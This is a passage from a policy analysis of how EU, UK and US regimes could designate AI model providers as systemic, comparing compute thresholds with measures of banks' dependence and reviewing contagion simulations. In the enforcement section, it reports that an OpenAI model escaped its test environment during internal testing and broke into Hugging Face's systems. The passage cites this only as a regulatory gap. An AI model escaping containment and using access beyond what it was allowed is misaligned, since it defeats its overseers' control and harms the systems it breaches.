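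Some models use only part of their network for each token, and only the active parameters count toward training compute. A model with 600 billion parameters that activated 40 billion per token would use 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. That is a third of the compute used by the model in the example, which has a fifth as many parameters.

The 10²⁵ threshold is no longer high. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this much computation costs about $7 million. The compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that the Commission could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵.

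The EU has not followed that advice. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, according to the extract in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission can change the figure through secondary legislation when technical progress requires it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold, above which a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is 10²³ training operations. A model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify, even if its training took more. The Commission gives the example of a model built only to transcribe speech. A specialised model that helped to clear payments between banks could therefore escape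 the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however many banks could not operate without it.

### Whether training compute still indicates capability

Critics of the threshold doubt that compute predicts a model's capabilities, let alone its danger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, though Cohere develops language models and so has a stake in the rules. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) undermine compute as a measure.

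Efficiency gains let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was far above it two years ago. Erben and colleagues accept this, but reply that the threshold should identify the current frontier, where developers have tended to use the saved computation for still larger training runs, and that the Commission can designate a capable smaller model by the second route. This is a good defence of the threshold as a first filter, but it leaves the Commission, which LexisNexis describes as under-resourced, to judge every efficient model below the threshold.

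Distillation is harder to answer. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less computation than the teacher needed. Erben and colleagues would count the computation that the trained teacher uses to help train the student, but not the computation used to train the teacher itself. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters processes 10 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the teacher's work takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the student's own training adds 6 × 10²³. The total is 8.6 × 10²⁴, so the student remains below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it.

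The rules for counting computation are unsettled. Recital 111 includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would rather exclude it, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced the data, though they acknowledge that the recital supports including it.

The third objection is that training compute leaves out the computation a model does when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems if it works through more steps or tries several answers before it replies. Erben and colleagues answer that customers apply these techniques after release, so a threshold for developers need not cover them. This is their weakest reply, because providers sell models with extended reasoning built in, including OpenAI's o1, an early example that the study itself mentions.

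In the guidelines that set the lower threshold, the Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable approach "at present", and it left room for benchmarks later. For the upper tier, one study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability and using it to identify the most advanced models. Such a test would catch a strong distilled model. But a model can be benchmarked only once it exists, so a regulator that relied on benchmarks alone would lose the early warning that compute provides.

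### Counting users

Wide reach is a separate reason to designate a model, whether or not it is at the frontier. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on politics may have little effect on one person, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion. They think this harm is less severe than the worst a frontier model might cause, but is almost certainly happening already.

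Röttger and colleagues propose that every company offering access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, report how many people use the model each month once the company's total user numbers pass a set level. The authority would add up the reported figures for each model. They suggest that reach should begin to matter at millions of users.

This would measure influence better than it would measure dependence. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, and they expressly exclude the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. A model that checked payments automatically might have almost no users by their count.

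The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already relies on user numbers, placing extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

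The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, stress that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. The count also leaves out businesses that use OpenAI's models through an API.

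OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections or users' well-being, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The DSA also calls these "systemic risks", but they arise from what people see on the service rather than from the disruption its failure would cause.

The Digital Markets Act, which imposes competition duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms, presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Act also includes a test of the company's financial size. The business-user figure matches the one in Annex XIII, although the Digital Markets Act counts active users. The Act's list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but does not name AI models. The first gatekeeper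 designations, in September 2023, did not include any chatbots.

### What providers in the tier must do

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

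A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers one way to meet these duties. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Röttger and colleagues found that all four risks selected in the third draft came from frontier capabilities and that the drafters had chosen this focus deliberately. Risks from reach appeared only among others that a provider might consider.

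None of these duties requires a provider to keep its service running. A provider could comply in full and still suffer a week-long outage, or withdraw a model at short notice. Several duties come close to continuity without reaching it:

- Cybersecurity could prevent an outage that an attacker causes, but not one that follows from a software fault, a shortage of chips or a business decision.
- Incident reports could inform the Commission of a grave failure. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a temporary outage may not qualify, and the report would in any case come afterwards.
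- Every provider of a general-purpose model, unless an open-source exemption applies, must keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on it. This may help them to notice a change in the model, but it does not oblige the provider to keep the old version available.

The Code's rules on internal management don't fill the gap either. Commitment 8 requires providers to decide who owns, oversees, monitors and checks each systemic risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The computing power is for managing risk, so the commitment doesn't reserve any capacity for customers.

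A provider could choose to treat the failure of its service as a further systemic risk and plan for it. The Commission could encourage this, but it would have to show that the risk fits the definition in Article 3.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*).

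The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models in the upper tier received additional questions about Article 55, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. These reports might eventually show which products rely on which model, but the AI Act does not use them as a test for designation.

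More than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received the requests, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The article also identifies a weakness in the claim that this approach lets a regulator act early. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in summer 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was still in internal testing. The Commission may therefore learn of a powerful model before release but face a dispute over whether the provider already owes the duties in Article 55.

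Once a model is on the market, the Commission can evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as a Commission spokesman reminded providers in September (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If banks and hospitals relied on that model for critical work, a recall would interrupt their services just as the provider's own withdrawal would.

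## The case for other remedies than designation

Designation places duties on the company that supplies a model, while two alternatives act mainly on the companies that buy it. Regulators can hold each bank responsible for its suppliers under existing rules and keep designation in reserve. They can also limit how far banks rely on any one provider, so that no single failure stops a large part of the system.

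### The Bank of England's case for existing rules

In her letter of 1 April 2026 to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Breeden defended the Bank of England's reliance on existing rules. She wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents "in a manner that would present systemic risk". She expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more of both. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the assessment came from the Financial Policy Committee, which also asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

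The Bank prefers rules that apply to a firm's decisions whatever technology the firm uses to make them. Breeden argued that such rules stay flexible while AI changes quickly. To gather evidence, the Bank surveys firms' use of AI every two years, studies concentration among model providers with an industry group called the AI Consortium, and is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

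Breeden left designation open, writing that an AI provider could become a critical third party if the failure of its service would threaten financial stability. She and the MPs therefore disagreed mainly about timing. Meg Hillier, the Committee's chair, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

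The Bank's assessment describes early 2026, and later evidence makes it less reassuring. In July the Bank reported that AI had added to financial stability risks, although *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (AJ Bell, 2026) attributes this to cyberattacks and high share prices rather than dependence on models. In October a survey by the Bank and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The survey covers AI in general, so the figure does not measure how many of those systems would stop if one general-purpose model failed.

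### What banks must already do

Banks already have duties concerning models and suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued principles on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The PRA has since discussed with banks' chief risk officers how the principles apply to AI, including how to rank models by importance, validate them independently and monitor their results.

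These duties address one danger that a provider's overseer could easily miss. An update might lower a screening model's scores, so that more sanctioned names fall below a bank's cut-off, which only the bank knows. A bank that regularly ran a set of known matches through the model could detect the change within a day, whereas an inspector at the provider might see only a model that worked as intended.

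Banks must also do their own due diligence, risk management and contingency planning for suppliers, including those under direct oversight, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published a standard way to divide security tasks between an AI provider and a financial firm.

Banks and insurers supported this approach at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, according to the Bank's summary. Their support shows that firms find the existing rules workable, but it is weak evidence that the rules control a risk that firms share, and firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new ones. Several participants also said that their usual validation method, which relies on understanding how a model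 turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results.

Supporters of existing rules can add that the UK already oversees Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds host many of the models banks use. If oversight makes those clouds more reliable, it also makes the models running on them more reliable. But a reliable cloud does not prevent a provider from withdrawing its model, or a model from making the same mistake at every bank.

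### The US approach

The United States has no public list of critical suppliers like those of the EU and the UK. But under the Bank Service Company Act, federal banking regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. They don't first have to find that the company's failure would threaten the financial system. A company such as FIS is an obvious candidate for examination. A model provider that deals only with FIS would be harder to examine, because it performs no service for a bank directly.

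US regulators issued guidance to banks on model risk in 2011. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes its main elements. A bank must subject its models to "effective challenge" by people with the competence to find flaws, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. The bank should examine a model more closely when its decisions are large or hard to reverse, and should keep monitoring it after approval.

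Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, think that this guidance is a sound basis for managing one bank's risk, but that a risk many banks share should not be managed bank by bank.

The US approach avoids a sharp line between designated and undesignated suppliers and gives suppliers no public status to advertise. But it provides no published list of the suppliers regulators consider critical, so banks and the public have less basis for asking why one was left out.

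### Entrenchment and implied public backing

Critics worry that designation could strengthen the companies it places under oversight by attracting more customers to them, which would increase the dependence that led to designation. A bank choosing between an overseen provider and an unfamiliar start-up may pick the overseen one, partly because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The EU rules add to this effect by requiring designated suppliers to tell their financial customers that they have been designated.

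Compliance costs could also favour large companies. The EU charges suppliers for overseeing them, and the UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If oversight cost a provider £2 million a year, it would take 0.02% of a large company's £10 billion revenue but 10% of a specialist's £20 million revenue.

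This objection is weaker than it seems, because small providers pay nothing unless they are designated, and most will not be. The burden would be heaviest for a specialist whose one product had become essential, such as the hypothetical model inside payment-clearing software. A fee that rose with revenue would ease the problem.

The other worry is implied public backing. Once a government declares that a company's failure could threaten the financial system, lenders may expect the government to rescue the company, and may charge it less for loans than they charge its rivals. Breeden's letter reports that debt is financing a growing share of AI investment, so this advantage could matter.

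Neither DORA nor the UK Act entitles designated suppliers to public money. A government would also feel pressure to rescue an undesignated provider if payments stopped without it. The expectation of a rescue therefore comes mainly from dependence, although designation may strengthen that expectation by publicly confirming the dependence. The EU and UK lists are too recent to show how designation affects competition or borrowing costs.

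### What buyers cannot do alone

No bank can see or reduce a shared dependence by itself, as Shelby also argues, and buyers have little bargaining power. Firms at the Bank's roundtables found contract talks slow because AI providers varied in how well they understood the rules for financial firms. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring firms and providers together to agree on minimum standards.

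Common standards could strengthen buyers' position without designation. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade association techUK proposed more consistent supplier assessments and contract terms covering model withdrawal. A provider that refuses one bank's request for six months' notice might accept the same term if every bank asked for it.

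Nagaraj and Lee give a mathematical reason to doubt that banks would do enough even with better contracts. In their model, a breach at one firm can spread to others, and each firm chooses how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a bank has links to four others, none of which leads back to it, and a quarter of any risk passes along each link. Prevention that is worth 1 to the bank is also worth 0.25 to each of the other four, so its total value is 2. Because the bank counts only its own benefit, it chooses half as much prevention as would be best for the group.

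In the network that Nagaraj and Lee simulate, a compulsory spending minimum set at the best level for the group reduces expected harm by 39%. Without it, firms spend too little because the model assumes they ignore losses at other firms. The model also assumes that a bank's best choice doesn't depend on what other banks do, so a meeting to encourage everyone to spend more would change nothing in the model.

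This result supports compulsory standards, but not necessarily designation. The minimum in the model applies to the banks themselves and is highest for those whose failures would spread furthest. A regulator could impose it through existing powers over banks.

### Limits on dependence

A regulator could instead limit how much firms rely on the same supplier. There is a precedent in bank lending, where international standards generally cap a bank's exposure to one borrower at 25% of its core capital so that a single default cannot ruin it. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, suggests studying similar limits for AI vendors. Nagaraj and Lee argue for both caps and a charge that rises with reliance on a shared supplier. The charge is modelled on the extra capital that the most important banks must hold. They would use both measures alongside designation.

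Limiting each bank's reliance on one provider does not necessarily limit the system's dependence. Suppose ten banks use two providers, and a rule bars any bank from sending more than half of its critical AI work to either one. All ten could comply by splitting their work equally, but then every bank would lose half its capacity for that work if either provider failed. Without the rule, five banks might use only the first provider and five only the second, so a failure would affect only five banks, but they would lose all of that capacity. The rule is better if banks can manage on half capacity. If they can't, it is worse, because a failure would disable all ten banks instead of five.

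A cap on each provider's share of the whole market would control concentration more directly. But once a provider reached the cap, it would have to turn customers away, and someone would have to decide which banks could use it.

Other measures would make dependence less dangerous without capping it. A rule could require banks to keep a second supplier ready for critical work. Portability rules could require providers and vendors to use common formats, so customers could move their instructions, data and connected software. TechUK also wants systems flexible enough for a firm to change provider without replacing everything around the model. A bank could also keep an open-weight model on its own machines, which would protect it if an outside provider withdrew its service. The value of all these measures depends on how quickly a bank can switch in practice.

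### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

Leytes, who works for the financial-crime software company NICE Actimize, built a simulation to examine how an attack on one AI vendor could spread through the banking system. It contains 60 invented vendors and 220 invented banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks. The banks have 1,400 financial exposures to one another.

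The simulation begins with an attacker who compromises one vendor. It then repeats three steps for each of 25 to 30 days:

1. A compromised vendor has a 10% chance of compromising each other vendor that shares a bank with it. It also has an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune.
2. A compromised vendor may disrupt each bank it serves. The chance is greater if the vendor handles more of the bank's AI work or if the bank relies heavily on AI. Each disruption adds between 0.10 and 0.35 to the bank's impairment, which runs from 0 to 1.
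3. A bank whose impairment reaches 0.40 passes losses to the banks linked to it. These equal 55% of the exposure multiplied by the level of impairment. A bank defaults if the losses it receives exceed 94% of its capital, and it then passes on the full 55%.

Leytes gave each vendor a criticality score and ran the simulation from different starting points.

| Starting point | Average peak number of impaired banks | Average loss |
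|---|---|---|
| One vendor of low criticality | 12 | None |
| One vendor of middling criticality | 71 | $194 billion |
| One vendor of top criticality | 128 | $1,612 billion |
| One top vendor, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 | $2,342 billion |
| Two top vendors at once | 187 | $3,021 billion |

In Leytes's model, compromising ten low-criticality vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks at the peak and caused almost no losses. Leytes concludes that concentration drives the extreme losses, rather than the number of vendors affected.

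Much of this pattern was built into the simulation, which tended to give more customers to vendors with higher criticality scores. An attack on one of those vendors was therefore bound to reach more banks. The dollar figures also have no empirical basis, because Leytes did not calibrate the simulation to any real country or vendor. Leytes warns against reading the simulation's numbers as forecasts.

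The rapid spread between vendors also follows from the chosen values. The average vendor shares a bank with about 41 others. Leytes divides the average number of vendors it could compromise each day by the daily chance of recovery:

0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 22.8

Each compromised vendor would therefore compromise about 23 others if none were already affected. An attack tends to die out only when this figure is below 1. With 41 neighbours, the daily chance of infection would have to be below 0.44%, rather than 10%. Leytes offers no measurement to support the 10% figure, and acknowledges that real attacks move through shared code and login systems, not simply through shared customers.

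This assumption matters for rules that require a second vendor. If every bank added a vendor, more vendors would share a bank, and the simulated attack would spread more easily. Splitting the work between two vendors would make each less likely to disrupt a given bank, but the bank would be exposed to both. The banks in the simulation also cannot switch vendors, so it leaves out the main benefit of these rules, which is that a second vendor can serve as a fallback.

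It also describes an ordinary outage poorly. If a software fault takes down Anthropic's service, OpenAI's does not go down too merely because both companies serve the same bank.

The result on repair time is more useful for policy. When repairs took twice as long, the average loss rose by 45%. Leytes recommends firm limits on how long the most important vendors may take to fix a flaw. A cap on banks' exposure would not speed up repairs, because the vendor controls them. Supervisors would need either authority over the vendor or contract terms that its customers could enforce.

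### Why risk from a shared model does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee's theory starts from a large group of AI agents that share a model. Each agent causes some harm through its own faults, and the shared model occasionally develops a fault that affects every agent at once.

In the worked example, an agent's own faults cause average harm of 0.15. The shared fault occurs in 3% of periods and adds 1 to each agent's harm. Each agent's expected harm is therefore 0.15 + (0.03 × 1), or 0.18.

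Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the average harm in the worst 5% of periods, a standard measure of extreme losses called expected shortfall. With enough agents, their individual faults average out to 0.15 in every period. The shared fault does not average out. The worst 5% of periods include all of the 3% in which it occurs, so expected shortfall is:

(0.03 × 1) ÷ 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75

This is more than four times the expected harm, and adding more agents doesn't reduce it. Without a shared fault, the figure would fall to 0.15. A simulation gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra but not the assumptions. The theory shows that a fault common to every agent cannot average out, but not how often real models have such faults or how many users each would affect.

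Nagaraj and Lee also calculate how the risk of irreversible harm, such as a payment that a bank can't recall, rises with shared reliance. They set the size of the harm at 1 and the chance that an agent causes it at 50% during a shared fault and 1% at other times. Expected shortfall is 0.304 if every agent is exposed to the shared fault and 0.157 if only half are. This almost proportional fall is the strongest theoretical support for limiting reliance on one model.

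However, it depends on the generous assumption that the agents outside the exposed group have no shared fault of their own. In practice they would probably use another provider's model, which could also fail. Suppose that in the first example, half the agents use a second model that also fails in 3% of periods, independently of the first model. Expected shortfall then falls from 0.75 to about 0.66 instead of halving. With four equally used models, it falls to about 0.43. Expected harm stays at 0.18 throughout because failures become smaller but more frequent. The reductions in expected shortfall are smaller if the models tend to fail together.

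Nagaraj and Lee also assume that detection comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. That assumption is reasonable for a single large payment, but if a faulty agent sent a thousand small payments over an hour, a bank that noticed the first few could stop the rest.

Their account of contagion supports using a variety of models to limit the spread of attacks, which is a different use from the one in Leytes's simulation. They multiply the average number of links each agent has by the chance that a compromise passes along a link. If the result is below 1, an attack stays small. With ten links and a 20% chance, the result is 2, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. If agents ran on different models and an attack written for one often failed on another, the chance might fall to 8%. The result would then be 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

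Using more providers slows an attack in Nagaraj and Lee's theory but speeds it up in Leytes's simulation, because the two make different assumptions about the attack. Nagaraj and Lee assume that it exploits a feature of the model, whereas Leytes assumes that it passes between any two vendors with a common customer. Choosing between them would require evidence about how real attacks spread.

Even on Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions, using a variety of models offers limited protection. Agents increasingly read one another's messages, and a deceptive instruction may work on several models even if a technical attack works on only one. Agents running on different models could also create a shared risk if they follow one another more closely under stress. Dividing agents into groups that cannot communicate would contain both problems, provided that an attacker could not enter every group at once.

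Shared reliance may also attract attackers. Under the theory's assumptions, the reward for attacking a shared provider grows with its number of users while the cost of an attack stays the same, so a large enough provider becomes the preferred target. But a provider with more customers can also afford better security, which would raise the cost of an attack and could offset some of this effect.

### What limits would cost

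A limit on dependence could force banks to use a weaker model for some of their work. Suppose the best model for screening payments raised 80 false alarms a day and the next best raised 120. A bank that had to split its cases equally between the two would face about 100, 25% more than with the best model alone. It might also miss more payments to people under sanctions.

A weaker model can raise average harm while making the worst periods less severe. If the second of the two models in the extended example failed in 6% of periods instead of 3%, expected harm would rise from 0.18 to 0.195, but expected shortfall would still fall from 0.75 to about 0.67. A regulator would have to decide how much additional average harm to accept in exchange for less severe worst periods.

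Using a second supplier also means more work. A bank would have to test each model separately, adjust its instructions and cut-offs for each, and keep checking that both still worked after every update. Firms at the Bank's roundtables said that shortages of AI expertise could already delay projects in their risk departments. A large bank could hire more people, but a small one might use AI less, or buy a vendor's product that contained both models and so depend on that vendor for both.

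Using more suppliers also adds security work. Each one may receive customer data and need access to the bank's systems, so a breach at any of them could expose the bank. An open-weight fallback avoids sending data to another company, but it makes the bank responsible for protecting and updating the model.

Regulators could reduce these costs by applying limits only to critical functions. A bank could then use a single provider for drafting emails and would need an alternative only for work such as payment screening. But regulators would still have to know which model each vendor's product used, which is also an obstacle to designation under DORA.

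## Whether capability or dependence should trigger designation

A regulator that chooses designation over rules for buyers must still decide what should trigger it. Financial law in the EU and the UK starts with which firms depend on a supplier, while the AI Act starts with what a model can do.

| | DORA | UK regime | AI Act's upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority designates | A supplier, assessed together with its corporate group | A legal entity, although oversight covers only its systemic services | A model |
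| Trigger | A numerical screen, then a judgement | The Treasury's opinion that a failure could threaten the financial system | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision |
| Who supplies the evidence | Mainly financial firms, through their registers | Mainly the financial regulators, with a reply from the supplier | Mainly the model provider, with alerts from the scientific panel |
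| Who decides | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury | The Commission, unless the provider accepts the presumption |
| Harm in view | Disruption of financial services after a large failure | A threat to financial stability or confidence | Harm from advanced capabilities to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Duties that follow | Inspections, information requests and recommendations | Resilience rules, incident reports, yearly self-assessment and binding directions | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
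| Review | Yearly update of the list | No fixed interval, but regulators regularly reassess the list | No fixed interval; a provider designated by decision can ask for reassessment after six months |

The unit of designation matters most for companies that sell both cloud services and models. Under DORA, the authorities consider the services of a corporate group as a whole, so Google's cloud and model customers would count towards one total. The Lead Overseer can also look beyond the services that support critical functions if necessary to address all relevant risks. In the UK, HM Treasury designates a single legal entity, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little cloud computing to outside customers, would have to reach any dependence threshold through their models alone.

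### Three invented providers

Three hypothetical providers show how far the results of capability and dependence tests can differ. P's model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and firms holding 4% of bank assets use it for critical functions. Q's model is below that training threshold but screens payments for firms holding 30% of bank assets. Firms holding 25% of bank assets use R's frontier model, all through a cloud company that the financial authorities have already designated.

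| | DORA | UK regime | AI Act's upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Misses it | Probably misses it (judgement) | Catches it |
| Q | Depends on the number and type of customers | Probably catches it (judgement) | Probably misses it |
| R | Uncertain (judgement) | Uncertain (judgement) | Catches it |

P must notify the Commission under the AI Act, whoever its customers are. It fails DORA's numerical screen because a supplier must meet every condition, and 4% is below the 10% threshold for assets. P could pass only if its model were much more widely used in another category, such as payment institutions. The UK Treasury could ask which firms make up the 4%. If one of them settled payments for many other banks, its failure would matter more than its assets suggest. Wraight reports that the UK government expects the total number of designated suppliers to remain small, so P is unlikely to be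 designated without a customer like that.

A 30% share of bank assets is not enough for Q to be designated under DORA. The European Commission's screen also requires a provider to serve 10% of the firms in a category. Suppose the EU has 1,000 banks and Q serves only the 12 largest. Q fails the screen because it serves 1.2% of banks. If Q instead serves 150 banks of all sizes, it meets both requirements. It then needs systemic customers outside banking, such as one clearing house or three large insurers, and at least 100 of its 150 banks must have no alternative or find it highly difficult to move.

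The UK test suits Q much better. The Treasury must consider how material a service is to essential activities, and payments are an easy example of these. The Treasury has also shown that it will designate a specialist by including Form3 in its November list. Form3 told Wraight that it runs its payment service across several clouds at once. Q's designation would still depend on the regulators noticing it and the Treasury agreeing.

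Under the AI Act, the Commission can place Q's model in the upper tier only if the model is general-purpose. A model that can do little except screen payments would not qualify. If Q has adapted a small general-purpose model, the Commission could designate it for having an impact equivalent to that of the most capable models. But that designation would be open to challenge, because Q has perhaps a few hundred business customers, far below the 10,000 at which the Act presumes a large market impact, and because the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities.

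R's model belongs in the AI Act's tier whether customers reach it directly or through a cloud. For the financial regimes, it also matters what the banks use the model for and who provides the service, and R's asset share doesn't show either. If the banks only draft emails with the model, R fails DORA's screen. If the cloud company signs the contract with the bank and pays R to run the model, R is a subcontractor, and DORA covers reliance on subcontractors. If the cloud company runs a copy of the model under licence, R may have no part in the daily service, and a fault in R's computers would not stop the banks' work, but R might still decide when customers lose access to an old version.

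The screen could also exclude R if the same cloud offers rival models, because fewer than 10% of banks may then say that moving would be highly difficult.

In the UK, R raises the same legal doubt as a model provider that sells only to software vendors, because the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* covers those who provide services to financial firms. Overseeing the cloud company would only partly fill the gap. The Act lets regulators demand information from a designated supplier and from people connected with it, including its controllers and other companies in its group. That would cover R if the cloud company owned it, but normally not if R were independent. Regulators would then have to ask the cloud company what it knew about R. They could direct the cloud company to prepare for the loss of R's model, but could not direct R to keep the model available.

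Form3's designation suggests that the UK Treasury is willing to designate a supplier that itself runs on cloud services. But Form3 deals with banks directly, so its designation doesn't settle R's case.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

The results differ because the AI Act uses "systemic" mainly to describe what a model can do, while financial law uses it to describe what happens to other firms when a service stops. Shelby describes the same split as two regulatory logics. Under rules for trustworthy AI, failure means harm, bias or opacity in a model or system, while under rules for operational resilience, it means intolerable disruption to a service that customers need.

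A provider can therefore do very well under one logic and badly under the other. Q's model might be accurate, fair and of no use to a terrorist, yet payments could stop if Q's computers failed. P's service might run without interruption while its model helped someone plan a cyberattack. Making P's service more reliable would not prevent that attack, and might even keep the model available to the attacker.

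The two regimes also impose different duties, and a regulator could not easily stretch one to cover both. The FCA states that designation in the UK is not the same as authorisation. If the Treasury designated R, the regulators could examine its recovery plans, but they would not be certifying that its model was safe. The AI Office can require R to test for dangerous abilities but has no clear basis for requiring a spare data centre.

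Shelby thinks banks have the same split internally. Model-risk teams assess an AI system's accuracy and fairness, while other staff plan for disruption, and the two groups rarely share a register. Shelby offers no survey to show how common this is, but it is a plausible warning for regulators, whose own responsibilities are divided the same way.

### Whether one threshold could serve both aims

The invented providers show why neither existing measure works alone. A single threshold would still be simpler for providers and the public. It might also reflect a connection between capability and dependence, since banks have reason to buy capable models, and the most capable model today may become one that many banks depend on.

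Suppose Q's model has 10 billion parameters and Q trained it on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training took 1.2 × 10²³ operations. To cover this model, the EU would have to lower its training-compute threshold more than eighty-fold, almost to the 10²³ operations at which the Commission usually begins to treat a model as general-purpose. The upper tier would then contain nearly every general-purpose model. The current pressure is to raise the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

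Lowering the dependence threshold from a 10% to a 4% asset share would cover P, but only after banks had begun to rely on it. No dependence threshold could cover a dangerous model with no customers in finance.

A score that combined capability and dependence would add two risks that cannot offset each other. A weapons-capable model is no safer because it lacks customers, and the failure of a model with modest abilities can still stop a bank's payments. A regulator could calculate such a score by dividing a model's training compute by 10²⁵, dividing the share of bank assets that depends on it by 10%, and adding the results. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and used by no bank would score 1.5, and a tiny model on which 15% of bank assets depended would score about the same. If the threshold for designation were 2, both would escape, although each exceeds the limit on its own measure.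 A threshold of 1 would catch both, but it would also catch a model at 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations and 5% of assets, which is below both limits.

The remaining option is to designate any provider that crosses either threshold and give all designated providers the same duties. This would cover P and R because of their models' capabilities, and Q because of the share of bank assets that depends on it. But Q would have to test whether a payment-screening model could help with biological weapons, and P would need continuity plans designed for a supplier that much of the banking system relied on. Matching the duties to the danger each provider poses would again require two tests.

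Separate tests are therefore better, and both should apply to R. The result of either test could still provide useful warning for the other. Suppose the share of bank assets that depends on P doubles every year, from 4% at the end of 2026. It would pass 10% in about April 2028, but European authorities using year-end data would first see a figure above 10% in their 2029 assessment, when it would be 16%. P would have been in the AI Act's tier throughout. If the authorities treated entry into that tier as a reason to ask banks about a model, they could follow its growth for two years before the numerical screen required a decision.

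Financial supervisors could also warn the AI Office if they discovered that many banks relied on Q, since the office might otherwise have no reason to look at such a small model. The AI Office could then decide whether Q's wide use created a risk that the AI Act covers.

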